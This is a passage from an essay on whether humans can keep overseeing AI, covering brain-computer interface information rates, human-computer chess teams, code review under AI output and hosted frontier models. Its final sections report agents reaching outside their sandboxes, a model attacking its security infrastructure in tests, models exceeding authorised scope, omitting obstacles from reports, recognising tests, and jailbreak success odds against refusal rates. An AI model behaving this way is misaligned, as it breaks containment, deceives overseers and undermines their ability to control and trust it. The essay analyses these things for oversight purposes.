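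Suppose someone using a 35-by-35 grid makes 50 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute. The grid has 1,225 squares, so each selection carries log₂(1,224), about 10.26 bits. The rate for the 47 net selections is 10.26 × 47 / 60, about 8.0 bits per second. The same 47 selections on a 6-by-6 grid would give only 4.0 bits per second, so a score means little without the grid size. To match the engineers' 10 bits per second on the larger grid, the person would need about 58 net selections a minute.

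In 2017, *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* reported that its best participant averaged 3.7 bits per second on a grid task. The previous highest figure for a person with a motor impairment was 0.93.

To convert words per minute to bits per second, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count five letters per word and only about one bit per letter, because English is so predictable. They cite a 2023 speech implant that decoded up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. Their expert typist produces 10 bits per second at 120 words a minute.

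| What the figure describes | Bits per second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting decoded from an implant, 2021 | 1.5 | 90 characters a minute |
| Grid task by implant, 2017 | 3.7 | Average of the best participant |
| Speech decoded from an implant, 2023 | about 5 | 62 words a minute |
| Grid task by implant, Arbaugh, 2024 | 8.0 | Best score, reported by Neuralink |
| Grid task by mouse, 2024 | about 10 | Neuralink's engineers |
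| Expert typing | 10 | 120 words a minute |

Newer results are harder to place on this scale. Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, decoded finger movements so that a paralysed person could fly a virtual quadcopter. This involves continuous steering, so there are no squares to count. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, on a benchmark the company designed. That figure describes how much information the device can transfer, while the grid score counts choices a person made, so it doesn't mean that anyone communicated 25 times as fast as Arbaugh.

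In a 2019 EEG experiment, *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, researchers extracted an average of 701 bits a minute from people's brain signals, but the same people could use only 183 bits a minute to control anything. The best participant's signals yielded 898 bits a minute more than the worst participant's, but the difference in control was only 47 bits a minute. Much of the loss came from the task, which offered 32 targets, worth 5 bits each, and allowed one selection every 1.5 seconds. Nobody could exceed 200 bits a minute, however good the recording was. A better task would raise this limit, but Zheng and Meister think there is another one that engineers can't raise.

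### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, almost regardless of the task. They estimate how many different actions someone could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys.

Tasks that involve little movement help show whether slow fingers are the main limit on how fast people handle information. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first looks at it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one in that time means taking in about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, while the record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits per second. If slow fingers were the main limit, perception should be much faster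 than action, but in these cases it isn't.

The senses take in far more information than behaviour uses. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at about 1.6 gigabits per second, roughly a hundred million times as much. They do not claim to know why the gap exists, but part of the answer seems to be that people pursue only one line of thought at a time, perhaps because brains first evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place.

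Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that one's inner life is much richer than anything one could express in real time. Because a person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, they feel able to think all of them at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk, with electrodes in his brain, would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and they say he could just use a telephone instead.

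If they are right, the increase of several orders of magnitude that Musk hoped for is out of reach. Arbaugh's 8.0 bits per second is a large gain for someone who cannot use his hands, but it is a little slower than a mouse. The limit would also apply to a merge in which an AI in the cloud did most of the thinking. The user could choose among about a thousand options each second, and the AI would decide everything else the pair did, so absorption could happen even with a perfect interface.

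Critics have questioned both the figure of 10 bits per second and the conclusions drawn from it. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle of Paradromics, uses about 40 for speech. Some of the gap comes from how bits are counted, since the letter method gives only 13 bits per second for English narration at 160 words a minute. Even if an interface raised someone from 10 bits per second to 40, the formula in the previous section implies that the fourfold gain in supervision would last eight months if the work to be checked doubled every four months. The gain would be fourfold only if supervision consisted entirely of communication.

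Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, considers the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. An implant that used this activity might control a robotic leg far more smoothly. It would help less with oversight, because people aren't supervising an AI when they send it signals unknowingly.

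There may also be a faster stream of thought that the body holds back. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all existing estimates come from people acting through natural bodies, and treats this as an open empirical question. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be faster by orders of magnitude, because brains evolved together with the bodies they control. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold, but brain rhythms kept much the same timing, possibly because muscles did too. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit.

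Angle, whose company sells high-capacity implants, argues that a slow output may still require a fast recording. A speed camera has to capture a sharp image of a number plate even though the number takes only a few dozen bits to send. He also thinks people care about more than the decisions they make. In a game he invents, the player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision, but a paralysed player who answered "left" and had a robot throw the ball would miss everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't support the claim that richer implants would let people make more decisions, which they would need to do to keep pace with AI.

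Jiang adds another limit, which is that the user must keep authority over the message. A more powerful decoder may pick up words that someone considered and rejected, or a movement they prepared and then cancelled. The person has to select such a signal and confirm it as their own before it can count as communication. Predicting intended words can save some of this effort, but confirmation increasingly becomes the bottleneck at higher speeds. A designer who removes it makes the system faster by letting it send messages the user hasn't confirmed.

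### An AI that completes the movement

Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people could simply tell a machine what they want and let it predict the rest. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried something similar with brain signals. Three people without impairments and one paralysed from the waist down wore EEG caps, and a decoder estimated the movement each of them intended. A second AI system, the copilot, combined this estimate with other information to infer the person's goal and help them reach it. This information included the history of the user's control and a video feed of the robotic arm, one of the researchers told the University of Illinois College of Medicine.

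In the first task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, the copilot made the unimpaired participants 2.1 times as fast at reaching targets on average, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast.

In the second task, participants used a robotic arm above a table with four blocks and four crosses. In one version, they had to move a single block to a cross. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants improved from 10 to 25 of 32, from 3 to 8 of 16, and from 12 to 30 of 32. In a longer version, participants moved all four blocks in a prescribed order. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed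 participant could not do this alone but took about six and a half minutes with the copilot. The review gives him a success rate of 93% in this version, against 31% for single blocks. At least part of this difference is due to the rules, because a single-block trial ended as soon as the participant put the block down anywhere, while in the longer version they could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

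The division of labour between user and copilot is clearest with the arm. The user steered it across the table. Once it came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of a block or cross, it automatically picked up or placed the block. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, so the user only had to aim roughly and the copilot did the precise work.

The participant supplied an estimated 9 bits of information, enough to pick one of the 576 sequences (4! × 4!) in which four blocks can go to four crosses. By Zheng and Meister's measure, a person could say this aloud in about a second, but the participant needed six and a half minutes. The copilot had made a very noisy brain signal usable, though still a slow way to give orders.

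The copilot also made mistakes. In some of the paralysed participant's early trials, it used a rule that combined the arm's direction of travel with its distance from each goal. With this rule, it twice failed to place a block on a cross that the arm had reached, and once picked up the wrong block.

Experts disagree about whether such help takes control away from the user. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), believes that the copilot reduces effort without reducing control. Angle argues that copilots which take over most of a movement make the user a passenger. In the UCLA experiment, the paralysed participant gained a new ability, and he ordinarily still chose the block and cross. But the experimenters had set every goal in advance, and the vision system looked only for cubes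 and crosses. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a user changed their mind halfway or wanted something the copilot didn't recognise.

Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with one patient and tasks unlike those of daily life. The sample was also selective. The team tested two more people with spinal injuries for a day but did not continue with them, because their EEG did not change enough when they attempted the leg movements the experiment relied on.

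### What devices can write to the brain

Implants that send signals into the brain are used mainly for treatment. According to *Neural interfaces*, a 2024 review, small currents through electrodes in the cortex can produce movements or artificial sensations, such as the touch in the 2021 robotic-arm experiment. Jiang describes two further uses, in which a device reads brain activity and stimulates the brain in response. An implant for epilepsy stimulates the cortex when it detects abnormal activity, and adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease adjusts to the patient's brain rhythms. Stimulation can also affect mood and behavior.

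Sight has proved harder. Some retinal implants stimulate the cells behind the optic nerve with signals from a video camera. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on this approach, every recipient was still legally blind. They recommend that a computer describe the scene aloud instead.

These devices produce a touch, a twitch or a change in rhythm, which is far from supplying a skill or an idea. Jiang explains that copying a skill would be difficult because a pianist's ability depends on the shape of their hands, the strength of their muscles and years of correcting errors by ear. A pattern copied from their cortex would not fit another person's body. Stimulation may help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could ever write facts or concepts, and Musk's proposal depends on that possibility.

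### Interfaces without surgery

Implants remain experimental, and any merge on the scale Musk and Altman imagined would almost certainly need a device people can wear without surgery. The UCLA cap is one such device, and its published results are modest.

Bridge Neurotech, a company that announced itself in October 2026, plans to use AI to decode ultrasound images that its device takes through the skull (Constantin, *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant*, 2026). Its first human study, in which volunteers do simple tasks while the device records, was still enrolling participants that month. The study accepts healthy adults and people who have certain synthetic implants in place of part of the skull, probably because ultrasound passes through these materials more easily than through bone.

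Merge Labs is at a similarly early stage and was still developing its technologies when it launched. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) describes Forest-1, Forest Neurotech's ultrasound system for imaging the brain, which is the closest thing to a result in the article. Imaging the brain is a necessary step, but it does not show that a user could control anything with the images.

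Conduit is a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text with non-invasive sensors. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, reports that the output of the company's models gets closer in meaning to what people wrote as the training data increases. Each tenfold increase in hours of recording raises the similarity score by the same amount. This is a useful sign that the method improves with scale, but the claim comes from an employee, and the score does not measure how many sentences the decoder gets right or how quickly a person could communicate with it.

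Bashkansky's forecasts go much further than this evidence. In these scenarios, people direct coding agents with a headband in 2027, and AI companies train models to accept encoded thoughts directly by 2030. By 2035, the technology can also write to the brain, and the AI feels like another limb. Bashkansky calls these scenarios optimistic but highly plausible.

In the 2027 scenario, the user has turned on automatic sending, so the headband's decoder passes on a new batch of thoughts every ten seconds. While making coffee, the user thinks briefly about what to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day, and an agent starts updating a chart for the meeting. Bashkansky presents this as a convenience, and it may well be one. By Jiang's standard, though, the user has not made a request, because the system acted on a passing thought that the user never selected or confirmed.

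## Chess teams of humans and computers

Chess is a good test of the hope that people who work closely enough with a stronger machine will keep contributing to the result. The UCLA copilot helped people whose brain signals were too noisy to steer a robotic arm alone. Chess players can easily tell a computer what they want, and in correspondence chess they have days to think about a move. If they still add nothing to a stronger machine, a slow connection cannot be the reason.

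### Advanced Chess and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) explains that computers were good at what humans were bad at and vice versa, which gave Kasparov the idea of making them partners. He played the first match of "Advanced Chess" in León, Spain, in 1998 against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each had a PC with a chess engine, a program that calculates and evaluates moves, and a database of a few million games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3, because the engines warned both players of tactical blunders, which cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether either pair was better than an engine without a human.

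A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess, open to any combination of people and computers, came closer to testing this. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs with US ratings of 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind can expect about 0.3% of the points.

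The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several engines on three computers. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them, then divided the analysis between themselves and compared the engines' evaluations of the best lines. They had studied which kinds of position each engine misjudged, and they looked for consequences beyond the engines' search depth. They also prepared their openings thoroughly. In the only decisive game of the final, they followed a recent correspondence game up to move 16. Later they rejected the pawn move that nearly every engine ranked first and moved their queen instead, so that their opponent would have to move his queen before advancing his central pawns.

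Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

The best evidence that people were contributing in 2005 comes from Hydra, a chess supercomputer. People with ordinary computers eliminated both Hydra machines before the quarter-finals of a Freestyle tournament (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Less than two weeks later, Hydra was leading Britain's top grandmaster, Michael Adams, by 2.5 to 0.5 halfway through a match (ChessBase, 2005).

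The people's contribution is less clear. The final was one win and three draws, which is very little evidence about a team's strength. Some of the winners' advantage may also have come from using several engines, which a simple program could have compared without any human. The tournament did not include such a program.

The advantage did not last long. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the sixth freestyle event, though only in the qualifying stage, and this is again a single result.

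### Draws in correspondence chess

Engines then became much stronger. Lichess' *Exact, Exacting* recounts how AlphaZero, a program that evaluated positions with a neural network, decisively beat the leading engine, Stockfish 8, in a match whose conditions remain somewhat controversial. Stockfish's developers later adopted neural-network evaluation. By 2022, engines were far stronger than the human world champion, according to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

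The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines, and in a recent world championship final they had 50 days for every ten moves. Its finals are therefore the longest record of strong players working with computers with plenty of time to think. The table's figures for the finals up to the 32nd come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA). The last two rows come from Tani's 2025 and 2026 editions of the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, written for the ICCF.

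| World championship final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 35.8% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 68.6% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |
| 34th | since December 2024 | 100% of the 54% of games finished by August 2026 |

The figures for the 32nd and 33rd finals overstate how competitive the games were. In the 32nd, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 were draws, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on a Chess.com forum. In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, during the tournament. The ten players who won against him this way drew all their other games, so they share the title.

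Jon Edwards, the winner of the 32nd final, denies that the best computers simply prevailed. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he describes his new opening ideas and long-term manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". In a 2017 game, for example, he found a move that appeared at first to lose a piece, and an engine had to search much deeper to confirm that it worked.

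Even Edwards thinks this has become very hard. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he says that one of his two wins in the final resulted from a clerical error. In another game, he tried to exploit a fixed pawn structure with a plan that extended far beyond what engines could calculate. He needed 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he tried something else and still drew. He suggests that such manoeuvring may be the main hope left for humans.

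The draw rates are weaker evidence than they look, because a draw may be the natural result of good play. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, thought so, and The Spectator Australia points out that games between unaided humans also end in draws more often as players make fewer mistakes. If chess is a draw with correct play, a person could improve on the engine's moves without changing the result. The finals also don't include an engine playing alone for comparison. Human contributions now almost never decide a top game, but the record does not establish that human choices make the engines worse.

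### When a person improves on the machine

A person who always accepts the machine's answer gets exactly the machine's results. To do better, they have to override it sometimes, and to do so mostly when it is wrong. Suppose that a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share *a* of cases. The person overrides a share *d* of its wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share *f* of its right answers, which spoils them. The pair's accuracy is then

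*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

The person improves the result only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, where *a* is the probability that the machine is right, *d* is the probability that the person overrides a wrong answer, and *f* is the probability that they override a right one. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person has to be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 99%, they have to be more than 99 times as likely.

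The table compares a fairly skilled person, who overrides 60% of the machine's errors and 5% of its right answers, with someone who overrides 10% of its answers at random.

| Machine alone | With the skilled person | With random overriding |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 99% | 94.7% | 89.2% |

The skilled person helps the weakest machine but makes the results worse once the machine is right more than about 92% of the time. The person's skill stays the same, but a more accurate machine makes fewer errors for them to catch and gives more right answers that they might change to wrong ones. Training them to catch more errors would only delay the problem, much as a faster interface would under the constant-factor objection.

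In chess, unlike in this model, several moves may be equally good, so an override does not always make the move worse. But the model helps explain why the 2005 winners' process worked. When two engines disagreed, at least one might be wrong. The winners knew which kinds of position each engine handled badly, so they could override the engines only in those positions.

It also gives a more exact meaning to absorption. A person is absorbed when the pair would do at least as well if the person accepted everything the machine proposed. Anyone in the lower rows of the table who wants the best result should stop overriding the machine, and then they contribute nothing. This can be hard for them to notice. A beginner who copies Stockfish's moves plays far better than before, and has good reason to feel that the partnership is a success. Absorption doesn't necessarily put people off, either. The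 2026 preliminaries of the correspondence championship attracted 221 players, 23% more than the year before.

### Experiments outside chess

Chess is unusual in having fixed rules, complete information and an undisputed result. To see whether the pattern found in chess holds elsewhere, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. The results are given in *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

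Combinations of people and AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Combining them produced a gain where people were better than the AI (0.46) and a loss where the AI was better (−0.54).

An experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks illustrates the difference. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI alone with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, a hypothesis that fits the model above.

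Results also varied by task, with a loss when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something such as a text or an image (0.19). The apparent gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the analysis provides little evidence about other arrangements.

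Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since used AI agents to collect newer experiments, all with generative AI. The October 2026 edition of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison rests on just 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers' small checks missed. *AutoAnalysis* gives no sign that better models have closed this gap, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems tested were probably older than the leading models of 2026.

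*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Dividing tasks this way could avoid absorption, but the finding is only a correlation.

### Programmers who approve code without comment

People who could still find errors may also stop contributing because they run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the developers merge it into the shared code.

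By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

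The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, so most of the extra work went into the product. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. These figures don't fit a simple bottleneck in human review, which one would expect to leave unfinished work piling up or let bad code through. AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review once He and colleagues allowed for size, author and date. They attracted slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

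The human reviews that disappeared may have been contributing little, or the AI reviewers may have replaced them well enough. Any damage may also have yet to appear. He and colleagues warn that merge and revert rates don't capture hidden defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A high merge rate is also poor evidence of quality when reviewers have become more lenient. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may have a different experience.

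Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code from 224 organisations, humans typically reviewed AI-written changes at a rate about 8 percentage points lower than other changes. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for much of it. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied, most pull requests that people wrote with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

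### Goals and accountability

There are reasons other than accuracy to keep a person involved. A chess engine doesn't have to decide what counts as winning, but a doctor's advice depends on whether the patient prefers a longer life or fewer side effects. A patient who chooses differently from the machine is not making an error. In an interview with Holodny (2017), in *Artificial intelligence and the interplay between machine learning and humans*, Kasparov similarly said that humanity's future role is to make sure it uses the machines' power "for our benefit". Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation, and that an AI may not share human values. They say it makes sense in such cases to ask whether people do better with the AI than alone.

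This is a strong reply about goals. But people who choose the goal also have to notice when the machine is pursuing a different one, which requires some of the judgment that absorption takes away.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally bad. With the 99% accurate machine in the table, the skilled person corrects 6 errors in every 1,000 answers and makes about 50 right ones wrong. The person is still worth having if an uncorrected error does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless override. When overseeing a powerful AI, a needless override might cause a day's delay while a missed error might cause a disaster, so a supervisor who lowers the average accuracy could easily be worth keeping. This does not hold if the supervisor cannot recognise the dangerous errors at all, for instance because the AI hides them.

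Accountability requires more than a person's name on a decision, because a reviewer who approves code without reading it can take the blame for it but has not controlled anything. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how thoroughly people review code, decide in advance which changes may go through without a human, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.

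## Powerful models kept on their developers' servers

Much like a cautious supervisor, developers who keep their strongest models on their own servers refuse some harmless requests and interrupt some honest work so that they can still restrict, correct or switch off the models. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can use Astra, so it is far from the sealed box that Sotala and Yampolskiy had in mind.

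### What a developer can do from its servers

When someone sends Astra a request, the text travels to a data centre, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The user never has the weights. OpenAI can therefore do several things that it couldn't do if it published the weights.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can give different customers different degrees of access. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would allow advanced cybersecurity work first for a small group of testers and later for a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses a wider range of requests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security research, to selected customers of another programme,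 Daybreak Red.

OpenAI can also monitor Astra with classifiers, programs that sort activity into permitted and suspicious. The classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action, but a task started by another company's software stops.

A rough calculation shows why this monitoring matters. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would get at least one past Astra's refusals with probability 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, and past GPT-5.6 Sol's with probability over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers are a further obstacle. But refusals alone would not stop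 a persistent person. A company that sees ten attempts from one account can close the account, but nobody sees the attempts on a downloaded model. Monitoring does take away some privacy, because OpenAI has to look across a user's conversations to notice the pattern.

A developer can correct a hosted model for all its users at once. If OpenAI finds a fault in Astra, it can fix the copy on its servers, and every user gets the fixed version with their next request. If it had published the weights, everyone with a copy would have to install the fix themselves, and anyone who preferred the faulty version could keep using it.

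Finally, the developer can suspend an account, stop a task or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room that monitors the tasks models carry out for its own staff and can stop them.

Users have none of these powers, and their only remedy is to stop using the service. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The company tightened its limits again for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and conceded that the new model was less useful than Astra even for permitted cyber tasks. All these powers also depend on nobody stealing the weights, because a thief could run the model outside the developer's control.

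### Restricting a model or restricting its abilities

Anthropic set stricter limits on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and writes programs that exploit them. In April 2026 it gave access to 13 large American firms, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. This arrangement, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before similar abilities became widely available.

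OpenAI sold Astra widely and tried to hold back one set of abilities, while Anthropic held back the whole model. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit, but it works only if the safeguards can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. That is often hard in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Anthropic did not have to solve this problem for the general public, but it had to choose which firms to trust, and the firms it left out got no help.

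Some evidence suggests that the head start was useful. A paper summarized by Mediafax compared the 13 firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 more per firm each month against a baseline of 29. In-house security staff found about 32 a month, up from 4. The gain was only about 40% when the 13 were compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison because those firms are more like the 13. Anthropic also picked the participants and may have chosen firms that would have improved anyway. The paper counted disclosed flaws but did not show how many were repaired.

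### Astra from August to December 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

Critical is the company's own category, from a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

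- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

Guarded servers did not contain every AI agent that ran on them. In 2026, agents that developers were testing or training reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face incident in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Astra was not involved in the incident, but the pause covered some of its training.

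The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI then continued with smaller projects under stricter controls but held back some large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It restarted the biggest of these on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, having decided that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, it began the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a staged launch, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers.

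Part of OpenAI's case was a test, based on the July incident, of whether a model would attack the security infrastructure around it instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so a good result gives only limited assurance about failures that nobody has thought of yet.

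The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested Astra's abilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The result supports OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as unusually dangerous. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the result does not show what a subscriber could do with the version on sale.

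In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. At the end of the month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for reliably staying within scope, so developers cannot assume that a well-behaved model's successor will also behave well.

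OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company had cut its research environments off from the internet and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting.

In mid-November, about seven weeks after the news that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are at the Critical level for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public release with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI systems. According to the company's safety report, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met when reporting on their work, and in early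 tests people could more easily get them to break their rules, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This is a serious problem for the whole strategy, because developers decide whether to release a model largely on the basis of its behaviour in tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and argues that only matching the previous model's alignment scores therefore amounts to a decline.

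Anthropic slowed down as well. Mathur (2026) reports in *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone* that by early December the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the initial training of its next one by at least six weeks. It had also introduced a 14-day trial period before its researchers could use a new model to make AI more capable.

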